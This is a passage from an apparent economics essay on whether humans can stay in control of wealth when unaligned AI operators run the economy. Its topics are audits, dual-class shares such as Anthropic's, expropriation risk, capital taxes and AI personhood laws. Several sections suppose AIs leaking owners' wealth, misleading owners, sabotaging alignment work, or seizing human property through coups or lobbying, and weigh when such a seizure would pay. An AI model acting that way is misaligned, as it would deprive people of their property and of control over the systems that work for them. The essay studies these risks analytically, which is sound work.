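Ely and Szentes's result depends on companies responding only to prices and noisy signs of performance, with nobody investigating where the faulty software came from or recalling every machine that runs it. Inspectors can also compare copies of software with the original, which isn't possible with animals. This check helps less when AIs train new AIs, because the new system isn't meant to be identical to the old one. The model gives a good reason not to rely on prices alone, but it doesn't show that human consumption would fall to zero in an economy with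 competent inspectors.

### How much auditing is worth

Inspectors cost money. Pinter also finds that when all companies check their AI agents more closely, useful production grows and wages rise. This makes honest work less profitable and partly restores the temptation to divert. Adding more checks may therefore not make people better off. But in Pinter's model, people are better off if a little money moves from new AI capacity into checks, because this reduces diversion and the risk of a common disaster without reducing useful output.

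The case for auditing is much stronger for owners who care about their share of total wealth. Spending on auditors has the same effect as an alignment tax if it uses up resources and enriches nobody else, while leakage lowers the owners' share by far more per dollar. If humans own 99 percent of all wealth, they could spend up to $100 on auditing to prevent $1 of leakage and still protect their share, but the limit falls to $2 if they own half.

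The teacher would not make that trade for herself, because if her fund spent $100 to recover $1, she would be $99 poorer, while the benefit to the human share would be spread over everyone. She would move her savings to a cheaper fund. Owners who act separately will pay for audits only until the last dollar spent recovers a dollar, so leaks that cost more to find than the audit would recover will remain. Stopping those leaks would require a law that made all funds pay for the same inspections, and inspectors who could understand what the operators had done.

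## Why a claim on profits may give little control

Even if operators are honest and the retired teacher earns the full market return, the teacher may still have little influence. A company can pay its shareholders all of its profit without letting them decide anything, which casts doubt on the last premise of the argument for passive ownership, that wealth gives its holder influence.

### Profits without votes

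A share usually gives its holder both a cash-flow right, which is a claim on part of the profits, and a control right, which is a say in decisions. For most shareholders, the control right is a vote for the board of directors, which hires and fires the managers. Companies can allocate the two rights in different proportions. If insiders' shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, insiders who own an eleventh of the company have as many votes as all the other owners combined.

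SpaceX's shares carry unequal votes. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, 2026) reports that Elon Musk owns about 42 percent of the company's cash-flow rights but controls more than 80 percent of its votes. The proportion of American companies that listed with unequal votes rose from about 10 percent in 2000 to about 35 percent in 2025.

It isn't clear that unequal voting rights cost investors money. Adams and Ferreira find that the evidence on company value is inconclusive, and they find no sign that chief executives last longer at companies with unequal votes. In some models, unequal votes make it easier for a better manager to take over, because a buyer needs fewer shares to get control. An owner who wants only the market return therefore has little reason to avoid such companies, even though she gives up influence by owning them.

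Shareholders can also lack control when every share has an equal vote. In 1932, the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means argued that the legal owners of large American companies no longer controlled them. When ownership is spread among thousands of people, none of them has much reason to supervise the managers. Suppose the managers of a $10 billion company waste $10 million a year, and finding out would cost $100,000. If the teacher owns $10,000 of shares, stopping the waste would earn her $10 a year.

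Millidge expects AI to widen this gap between owners and managers. Managers concentrate on one company, while an index investor owns thousands and has little reason to study any of them. Investors today can mostly just prevent the worst abuses. AI managers would be smarter and faster than the human owners and better at coordinating with one another. They would also work in new industries that the owners found hard to understand. Millidge suspects that humans could lose practical control long before they lost legal ownership.

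### What Anthropic's public shareholders receive

Anthropic's stock market listing is an extreme example of separating a claim on profits from control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five classes of shares set out in the company's October 2026 filing. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) is the source for the employees' class.

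| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | Yes | 49.9% on general matters, shared among all holders |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires them |
| F (a single share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% on general matters |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to protect Anthropic's mission | No | Elects most of the board |
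| E | Employees | No | Votes on certain protections |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders' share is enough to elect the other three, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Someone who bought every Class A share from the public would still elect nobody. The exception is when most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, because their share is then split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Otherwise, according to the filing, Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

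A public shareholder therefore gets a sellable claim on future profits and a vote that rarely matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that there will be no dividends. Her return depends on the share price, so she can't use cash payments to check the company's accounts.

The terms of the sale suggest that these votes are worth very little. Anthropic (2026) reported selling about $26 billion of non-voting Class N shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The companies paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for shares with votes. The comparison isn't perfect, because a Class N share becomes a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

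Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, so together they own roughly 9 percent of the company. They have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, which would leave them with under 2 percent, but they would still have a majority of the general vote. Issuing new shares doesn't dilute that majority.

A group's share of control can thus differ greatly from its share of wealth. If every company had this structure and unaligned AIs held the F and T shares, humans could own 99 percent of all wealth and still lose almost every vote. If humans held those two shares instead, they could keep legal control even after founder dilution took most of their wealth.

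The founders' control ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders would take longer to replace the board. The trust's share of control has no end date, and existing trustees choose new ones. Mowshowitz expects the founders to largely run the company until enough of them leave, and notes that they can overrule the trust if the employees join them.

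None of this necessarily makes the teacher worse off. If votes followed money, the largest investors would have most of the control, and they might care more about profits than about her safety. Anthropic's structure instead depends on the judgment of a few people. In Stokel-Walker (2026), *As Anthropic Goes Public*, the law scholar Kevin Frazier calls this a gamble on their character.

Legal control can also fail when someone tries to use it. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, the chief executive. Four days later, after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving the board. People still dispute what happened, but the directors' legal authority wasn't enough to keep him out. The employees had power because OpenAI couldn't operate without them, and an AI that did all the work at a company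 could have the same power.

OpenAI's nonprofit now has stronger formal rights. It owns 26 percent of the business but can appoint and remove every director, and its safety committee can stop the release of a model. Stokel-Walker points out that having the right to intervene is different from intervening.

### When every human is a passive owner

A single passive owner can rely on other people to watch the companies she owns. A fund with 5 percent of the wasteful company would gain $500,000 a year by stopping the waste, so it may pay for the investigation. The teacher would then get her $10 for free. She also benefits from investors who refuse to buy bad shares, employees who report fraud and police who arrest thieves.

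If all humans are passive, they have no active owners to rely on. Unaligned AIs run the factories and power stations, and may also keep the share registers and write the reports that owners read. If they run the armies too, no human or aligned AI controls physical assets or military force, or has independent information. Humans still own 99 percent of everything according to the records, but they can't do anything with it unless the unaligned AIs cooperate.

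David Duvenaud made a similar point in the interview with Wiblin. Kings once owned nearly everything in their countries and had absolute power, yet many became figureheads. He fears that humans could become like a useless head of state in a machine economy that they neither run nor understand.

Passive ownership is also harder to reverse for humanity as a whole than for one investor. A teacher who dislikes her fund can sell it and hire an adviser next week. If humans as a group wanted to take back the world's chip factories, they would need aligned AI that could run them. That AI would have had no practice, and it would be replacing unaligned operators that had improved with years of experience, so an alignment tax that started at two percentage points might have grown to ten by the time humans wanted to switch.

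### How passive money supports unaligned operators

Passive ownership also greatly increases the amount of capital that unaligned AIs run. Suppose humans own $99 of every $100. If they hire only aligned operators, unaligned AIs can run only the $1 they own themselves. If all humans become passive owners and hire whoever earns the most, unaligned AIs run the whole $100.

Buying shares gives an operator money directly only when the operator is selling them. Investors paid about $93.5 billion in Anthropic's public offering, and about $91.6 billion of it went to the company. When those shares later trade on the stock market, the money goes to other investors. Demand from passive funds can still help a company by raising its share price, which lets it raise a given amount of money by selling fewer new shares.

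Owners who care only about returns also give developers no reward for reducing the alignment tax until it is eliminated entirely. Suppose unaligned operators earn 20 percent and aligned ones earn 18, and a developer finds a way to raise the aligned return to 19. These owners still choose 20, so the developer wins no customers. If some owners were willing to give up a percentage point for safety, the developer could sell to them immediately and use the money to improve its AI further.

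Better aligned AI would still force a cartel of unaligned operators to pay owners more, but the owners would get that benefit without paying the aligned AI's developer.

Passive owners would still pay for aligned AI to do custody, voting and checking. If they spent 0.3 percent of their wealth on this each year, owners of $99 would pay aligned developers about 30 cents. If the developers' AI managed all of that capital instead, and running it cost $2 a year per $100, they would receive nearly $2. Passive ownership would therefore leave them with about a seventh of the revenue, although that revenue would come from checking on other AIs, the skill owners most need them to develop.

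The teacher can't change this by herself. If she sells her shares in a company run by unaligned AI, someone else will buy them. If all humans refused to own such companies, the boycott would be extremely effective, because the AIs would have only $1 to replace the humans' $99. But each person could earn more by not joining.

### Votes, covenants and auditors

If companies had ordinary shares with equal votes, humans who held 99 percent of them could replace any board by voting together. An aligned AI could read every proposal and vote on a small shareholder's behalf at little cost, which removes one reason small shareholders have had so little influence. But if only unaligned AIs can run a chip factory, owners who dismiss one will have to hire another.

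Owners can also set conditions by contract, even if they have no votes. Lenders do this with covenants, which are promises by the borrower, such as to give inspectors access or keep a certain amount of cash. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock in stages, as Anthropic received and installed AMD's chips. Google also offered financing on conditions. Zinner notes that such contracts give suppliers rights that their shares don't, but that this doesn't show suppliers have used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

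The same deals show how this kind of leverage can disappear. At the time of the listing, Google and AMD bought $12.5 billion of stock, which counted toward the money they had already promised. Anthropic therefore no longer has to meet their conditions to receive that money. An AI company that could fund its growth from its own profits might never need to accept a covenant.

Aligned auditors could tell owners when to vote against a board or enforce a covenant. Their findings would be most useful if an aligned operator was ready to take over. Humans could keep one ready by always having aligned AI run part of their capital, which would reduce their returns only slightly. In the economy where aligned operators earn 18 percent and others earn 20, humans who did this with a tenth of their capital would earn 19.8 percent overall. With no leakage, their share would fall from 99 percent to 98.8 percent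 after a century.

Which tenth they chose would matter a great deal, because power grids, chip factories, share registers and weapons would give them far more control than a tenth of the world's hotels. Aligned developers would also get paying customers and practice at running important businesses. But each owner would prefer that someone else accept the lower return, so governments would probably have to organize the arrangement.

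### Which kinds of ownership give people more control?

*Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) compares ways of sharing wealth once AI can do most human work. It ranks the main proposals by how much control each would give people over the capital that supports them. The table separates voting from non-voting shares because an individual's capital could take either form.

| Design | Who votes the shares | What a citizen can do if she dislikes how companies behave |
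|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Private owners | Vote for politicians who will tax or regulate them |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Vote for politicians who will change how the fund votes |
| Non-voting shares held by individuals | Other owners | Sell her shares |
| Voting shares held by individuals | Each citizen | Vote against the board or sell her shares |
| Equipment held by individuals, with kill switches | Each citizen controls her own machines | Redirect them or shut them down |

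A government that relies on taxes to pay for cash transfers has power only over companies that do business in its country. A shareholder, whether an individual or a sovereign wealth fund such as Norway's oil fund, is entitled to dividends and votes even if the company moves abroad.

Individual ownership doesn't always give people more control than a state fund. If 10 million citizens each own a few voting shares, most of them may never vote. A fund that votes all those shares together could force a company to change its policy, though this gives citizens control only if they control the fund. Voting shares also help only if their holders can win votes. If a government gave every citizen Anthropic's Class A shares, they could vote but would hardly ever win.

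People could also use cash transfers to buy as much control as they wanted. Trammell and Ho give three reasons why governments might provide capital instead of cash. People might save too little or invest badly. When a few owners control most of the capital, they may endanger everyone else, especially if machines can fight. A large fund can also coordinate votes and reach private investments more cheaply than millions of separate savers.

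A kill switch would let a machine's owner turn it off. Trammell and Ho compare this to a strike, in which workers stop production by withholding their labor. They present the switch as an extreme case that illustrates the principle, and warn of immense risks if it were done badly. The switch would also have to be one the operator couldn't disable, and an owner who used it would lose her income from the machine.

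Cash transfers may be safer than this ranking suggests. Nearly every rich country makes large payments to people whose labor is not highly valued, especially the elderly, and Trammell and Ho see no law of nature that would prevent this from continuing indefinitely. But today's taxpayers, officials and soldiers are human, and many expect to be old one day. Unaligned operators would have no such reason to continue the payments.

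### What owners can't buy

A diversified owner can share in a rival's success only if the gains go to the owners of something she can buy. An AI can often gain influence without producing such gains, for example by persuading voters to trust it, winning over a regulator or securing the loyalty of an army. Even if the AI belongs to a listed company, shareholders receive the company's profits while the AI keeps the influence, so owning shares can't protect her against a coup.

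Money can't buy some of the things that control requires. For example, Anthropic's founders don't offer their controlling share on the stock market. More money also may not let humans decide as fast as an AI, or understand a factory that only its operator understands. And they can't hire an aligned operator as productive as the best unaligned one if nobody knows how to build one. Passive ownership avoids this last problem for people who want to earn a return, but not for people who want to control what happens.

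In his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separates an agent's labor from the values that direct it. A parent can hire a security guard much stronger than she is, and the guard's work still serves her love for her children. Perfectly aligned AI could similarly work for human values without humans having to compete as workers. But Carlsmith argues that holding those values may still put people at a competitive disadvantage.

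Passive ownership deals with some of these costs better than others. One agent may refuse to lie while its rival lies whenever lying is profitable. The teacher could own shares in the liar and receive the same return, but her money would support lying, which she considers wrong. Humans also need to protect their fragile bodies, and may spend heavily to stop their successors' values from drifting. These costs work like the spending gap, so owning the market doesn't remove them.

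Carlsmith's most worrying example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something else wouldn't copy this strategy, even if its AI followed instructions perfectly. Investors couldn't share in the gains, because the locust would burn the resources that might have paid them.

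Bargaining doesn't help, since the locust wants to consume resources quickly. Carlsmith mainly considers preventing such agents from arising or becoming powerful, though he warns that the control this requires could itself become oppressive. A commenter is less worried, because they see perhaps an 80 percent chance that territory in space will be easier to defend than to attack. They therefore estimate that leaving locusts alone would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. But defenders need ships and weapons that will obey them, so owning 99 percent of humanity's ships won't be enough if unaligned AIs operate all of them.

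## When property claims stop being honoured

The retired teacher's shares are entries in a register, and they are worth something because a court would order the company to pay her and officials would enforce the order. Courts have protected idle owners for a long time, but always in economies where other humans did the work, ran the courts and served in the army. If AI takes over those jobs, human owners will rely on a legal system that no longer depends on human work. Expropriation is the loss of an owner's claim through seizure, confiscatory taxation, a change in the law or a failure to enforce the claim.

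### A yearly chance of losing the claim

Let h be the chance that an owner loses her claim in any given year. If unaligned AIs receive whatever humans lose, and nothing else changes, then

expected human share after t years = starting share × e^(−ht)

If property claims have a 1 percent chance of failing each year, humans can expect to have 37 percent of their original share after a century. The outcome depends on whether claims fail separately or together. If each country has an independent 1 percent risk, humans lose a little at a time and end up near 37 percent. If a single event such as a coup would cancel every claim at once, they have a 37 percent chance of keeping everything and a 63 percent chance of keeping nothing. A global index fund protects an investor against separate failures in individual countries, but not against an event that cancels every claim.

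The risk is unlikely to stay constant. Suppose it starts at 0.1 percent a year and doubles every 20 years as humans' ability to defend their claims halves. The exponent is then the sum of the yearly risks so far.

| Part of the original share that humans can expect to keep | Risk stays at 0.1% | Risk stays at 1% | Starts at 0.1%, doubles every 20 years | Starts at 1%, halves every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
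| After 50 years | 95% | 61% | 87% | 79% |
| After 100 years | 90% | 37% | 41% | 76% |
| After 150 years | 86% | 22% | 0.6% | 75% |

If the risk keeps doubling, property looks fairly safe for two generations but is almost certainly gone after 150 years. A long record of secure property would therefore be weak evidence that property will stay secure. If the risk keeps halving, humans can expect to keep about 75 percent of their share forever, even though the risk starts ten times as high.

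Even a very small risk of expropriation matters when humans own nearly everything. Expropriation counts toward the same limit as leakage. For a human share of 99 percent and an alignment tax of two points, that limit was 0.02 percent of human wealth a year. If putting unaligned AI in charge of all capital adds more than a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of losing everything, humans would have a higher expected share by paying the tax, but nobody can estimate the risk that precisely.

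### Why states have needed their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens largely because they need their labor, taxes and military service. The need for educated workers and willing recruits gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. States funded by oil revenue need their citizens less. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and they tend to be less responsive to everyone else. A state funded by taxes on AI companies could become unresponsive for the same reason.

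The teacher also pays taxes, on her dividends, but this gives her little bargaining power. A worker can stop working if the state treats her badly, but an AI-run factory produces just as much after the state transfers the teacher's shares to someone else. States today also avoid seizing factories because doing so discourages investors from building new ones. That protects the teacher only while the state needs human savers, and AIs that reinvest their own earnings could replace them.

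Human soldiers and police have been another protection, since they can refuse orders. A government that treats them or their families too badly also risks a coup. As a last resort, citizens can revolt. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated weapons and surveillance to weaken all these checks. Whoever directed the machines could then take property by force without persuading many people to help.

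Asking the state for protection can make the problem worse. If humans lose their income and the government supports them by taxing AI, they come to depend on the government while it depends less on them. The state then has economic power over the people who are supposed to control it, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as shifting the burden.

### Losing property lawfully

An owner can lose her property even while the courts still function. Suppose the majority owners of a chip company also own a private firm, and they arrange for that firm to buy the chip company for half its real value. Laws that protect small shareholders are meant to prevent this, but somebody has to notice that the price is too low and prove it. The majority might instead pay themselves large consulting fees and stop paying dividends. If AIs draft the contracts, the accounts and eventually the laws, no human may be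 able to follow the argument over whether the small shareholders were cheated. If there are also convincing forgeries, a small shareholder might not be able to prove what she owned before the sale.

An aligned AI would help an owner protect her claims, but only if it understands the law about as well as the opposing AIs do and a court is willing to act on what the AI finds.

Taxes can also shrink passive owners' share of capital. Suppose a state taxes all capital at 5 percent a year and spends the money on projects that unaligned AIs choose and own. The AIs pay the same rate but get their money back, so the human share of capital halves every 14 years. If capital earns 20 percent, human owners still get about 15 percent richer each year, so few of them may object until they have lost most of their share.

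A tax on land affects people who use their land before it affects people who rent it out. Suppose a family grows $1,000 worth of food a year on a field that a data center would rent for $50,000. A yearly tax of $40,000 forces the family to stop farming, but an owner who rents the field to the data center keeps $10,000. If the tax rises above $50,000, nobody will want to own the field.

High prices could do similar damage without any tax. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which AIs outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich. People who own nothing would suffer first, while passive ownership offers some protection because the teacher's fund owns part of the companies that sell the energy.

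### Why AIs might want to protect human property

AIs that own property would benefit from secure property rights. If they can earn money and buy what they want, they may have little reason to start a war that would destroy wealth and that they might lose. Confiscating human shares would also show every AI investor that its own shares could be confiscated. AIs become obsolete when better models appear, so an AI might want a legal order that protects owners who can no longer compete. Retired people already live under such an order. Younger people could easily overpower them but rarely vote to take their savings.

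This argument fails if AIs can agree on a rule that applies only to humans. States have often seized the property of one group while protecting everyone else's. AIs may also lack younger people's reasons to spare the old, such as love for their parents. An AI that cares about a goal more than its own survival may not mind becoming obsolete if its successor has the same goal. Secure property appeals most to those who don't know who will be strongest later, so an AI that was sure of remaining the strongest would have less use for it.

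Passive ownership is supposed to let humans keep most of the wealth, but the larger the human share, the stronger the incentive for AIs to seize it. Suppose AIs own $1 of every $100 and could try to take the rest, but would lose their dollar if they failed. On average, they would gain from trying if they had more than a 1 percent chance of success. If they owned $50, they would need more than a 50 percent chance.

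An AI that follows the Kelly rule never stakes all its wealth on a bet that can fail, so it would not risk everything to seize human property by force. But it might spend 1% of its wealth lobbying for a tax on passive owners. Cautious AIs are therefore more likely to threaten human property through the law than through force.

### Officials and owners with honest advisers

Human leaders have strong reasons to prevent a general loss of control. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power if AI were aligned. They could ask truthful AI advisers where events were heading. They are also few and deal with each other repeatedly, so each could punish anyone who broke an agreement. The problem would develop slowly enough for them to respond as evidence came in. Davidson guesses that every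 human losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Davidson accepts that the argument is much weaker if AI is misaligned, and passive ownership is meant for people who use misaligned operators. Leaders could still keep aligned advisers for the most important questions. But those advisers would have to be good enough to recognise when the operators were misleading them, and the leaders would have to act on a warning while they still controlled the police and the army.

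The teacher may lose her shares even if leaders keep their power. A small group of officials could take everyone else's property and leave the total human share at 99 percent. Davidson considers this kind of concentration a serious risk.

Davidson also doubts that AI would stay mildly misaligned for long. People will ask millions of AIs to work on alignment. If those AIs are cooperative enough, they will make better-aligned successors, which will improve alignment further. If they aren't, they may sabotage the work and seek power. Passive ownership depends on an intermediate case, in which AIs don't share their owners' aims but keep paying them dividends. If that situation lasted only 20 years before researchers eliminated the alignment tax, a 1 percent yearly risk would reduce humans' expected share by about 18 percent. Passive ownership looks more reasonable over that period than over several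 centuries.

Ordinary citizens might also find a new source of bargaining power. Some scholars think democracy spread because industry gave economic power to large numbers of workers, who could then organize. Trammell replies that the ability to cause damage also gives people power, and that this ability may stay widespread after their labor becomes useless. Societies would have to deliberately create a safe version of this power, much as people started going to the gym when their jobs no longer kept them fit. This would fail if a state could detect and stop all resistance in advance, and it would be dangerous if too many people could do too much damage.

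### Whether economists can assume that the law survives

Economic models usually take secure property as given. Critics of Trammell's essay, among others, object that this hides the most important question, which is whether property claims will be honoured. In practice, a property right is often a row in a database, backed by a state able and willing to enforce it. The critics accept the mathematics but doubt that the results are much of a guide to the future. They point out that a forecast that depends on ten unstated assumptions, each with a 60 percent chance of being true, has only a 0.6 percent chance of holding.

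One reply is that most of the supposedly missing assumptions amount to assuming that AI will be aligned and that the institutions of law, markets and democracy will survive. An economist could state both in a sentence and then proceed with the analysis. Readers who think either is unlikely would find the analysis less interesting, but it wouldn't mislead them.

The critics answer that this isn't enough to settle who gets what, because an AI can be aligned with something other than the interests of living people. Suppose a rich philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science, puts AIs in charge because they are more reliable than human trustees, and tells them to reinvest everything. Even if he later changes his mind, neither he nor anyone else can spend the money. If enough capital ended up in such foundations, humans could own almost nothing even though no AI had disobeyed an instruction.

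The 0.6 percent figure is too pessimistic because it treats the assumptions as independent. Governments that still enforce contracts probably also have working markets. If the ten assumptions were either all true or all false, the chance would be 60 percent. But the foundation example is a good objection to a one-sentence disclaimer. Economists can reasonably study what happens if property claims are still honoured, as long as nobody mistakes the answer for a forecast. A forecast would have to include the chance of expropriation and specify which humans could use the wealth.

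### Taxing capital that can move

Humans could also defend their share by taxing, for instance, AI wages or the wealth of the heaviest savers. Trammell expects redistribution to become politically easier in one respect after full automation, because governments will no longer need to reward hard work by letting people keep most of what they earn. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than wages. But these taxes would discourage saving, which slows the whole economy's growth when that growth comes from accumulating capital.

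Who receives the revenue from a capital tax affects the human share of capital more than who pays the tax. Suppose a government taxes all capital at 3 percent a year when humans own 99 percent of it. If humans receive and save all the revenue, their share rises by only 0.03 percentage points a year, because they paid nearly all of the tax themselves. If unaligned AIs receive and save it, the human share falls by 2.97 points. At this level of ownership, humans therefore stand to lose 99 times as much from a tax that funds AIs as they could gain from one that funds humans.

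The tax becomes more useful as the human share falls. If operators leak a fraction f of human wealth each year and a tax at rate w pays all its revenue to humans, who save it, the yearly change in the human share s is

w(1 − s) − fs

The share settles at w/(w + f), where w is the tax rate and f is the leakage rate. With a tax of 3 percent and leakage of one percentage point, the share settles at 75 percent. Without the tax, it would fall toward zero.

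Governments would still have to collect the tax, and capital can leave. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make leaving easier, because fast growth lets investors redirect their capital quickly, robot factories don't need skilled local workers, and some capital may operate at sea or in space.

A single country that refuses to cooperate could therefore attract most of the world's capital. Suppose a tax haven starts with $1 of every $100, capital earns 20 percent a year, and all other countries tax capital at 5 percent of its value each year. Owners elsewhere maintain their existing factories but send all their after-tax returns to the haven, which also reinvests its own returns. The haven has $34 after two years and $113 after five, more than the $99 in the rest of the world.

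Trammell points out that today's tax havens stay small because their economies depend on their populations, so bigger countries can punish them easily. An automated haven might outgrow every country that wanted to punish it, and perhaps threaten them militarily. Other countries would have to agree on a tax and enforce it before that happened. AI might help them detect cheating and make credible promises to punish it, but Trammell calls this a tenuous hope.

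Governments can tax land without worrying that its owners will move it abroad. But all natural resources together earn only about 5 percent of the world's income. If total income were 20 percent of wealth, even a tax that took all of those earnings would raise only 1 percent of wealth a year.

The mobility of capital also protects the teacher, because her fund can invest elsewhere if her government taxes idle owners heavily. A worldwide agreement that stopped AIs from avoiding tax would remove this protection. She should want such an agreement only if she expects humans to still control the governments that set the rates long after it is signed.

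### Whether AI can own property today

An AI system can't own property in its own name in the United States, because current law doesn't recognize it as a legal person. AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts four states that have gone further and banned AI personhood: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. The Utah Legislature (2024) defined legal personhood as the legal rights and obligations of a person, and barred government bodies, including courts, from granting it to AI or recognizing it in AI. Tennessee's law, which became a public act in April according to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state code.

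Legislators have introduced bills denying AI legal personhood in 12 states since 2022. Recent ones in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI from owning property, and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient. Oklahoma's House passed a related bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) describes a Kentucky legislator's planned bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it as a shield from criminal liability. Such laws change little for now because AI doesn't have these rights. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognizing AI as a person later.

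An AI might get around the bans by running a company, which is already a legal person that can own property. The bans don't settle whether an AI may do this. Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, is considering a new type of company, the "artificial intelligence company", with an AI agent managing its day-to-day business. The company could hold and sell property, take on debts and go to court in its own name. Delaware's Secretary of State and the chief executive of Norm Ai describe the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026).

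The company would have a single member, either a person or another legal entity, responsible for keeping enough money in it. The draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would require applicants to swear that they can terminate the AI agent and would limit the program to 30 months. It is not yet law, and *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported on November 19 that nobody had introduced it in the state legislature.

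Under this draft, the AI would control property but not own it, much like the operators that passive owners hire. But Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue in *The Rights Monster* that it would give the AI agent a corporation's rights in practice, which makes the state bans unstable. They also argue that almost any rights for AI could lead step by step to human disempowerment, and they want the law to require human control over AI systems. Their concern would be much more pressing if a later law dropped the outside member or let AI-run companies own one another in a circle, because AIs could then accumulate capital that no human owned, even in a country that banned AI personhood.

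But if AIs can't own anything, they have less reason to protect property. The researchers Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue, according to AI Frontiers, that advanced AIs should perhaps be able to own property and make contracts, so that the law can hold them accountable. A court can fine an AI that has money, and the AI may behave better to avoid the fine. The same rights could help it grow rich at humans' expense. If ownership let AIs gain an extra 0.2 percent of human wealth each year, ownership would have to reduce the yearly chance of expropriation by more than 0.2 percentage points to raise humans' expected share. There is no evidence yet on whether it would reduce that chance, or by how much.
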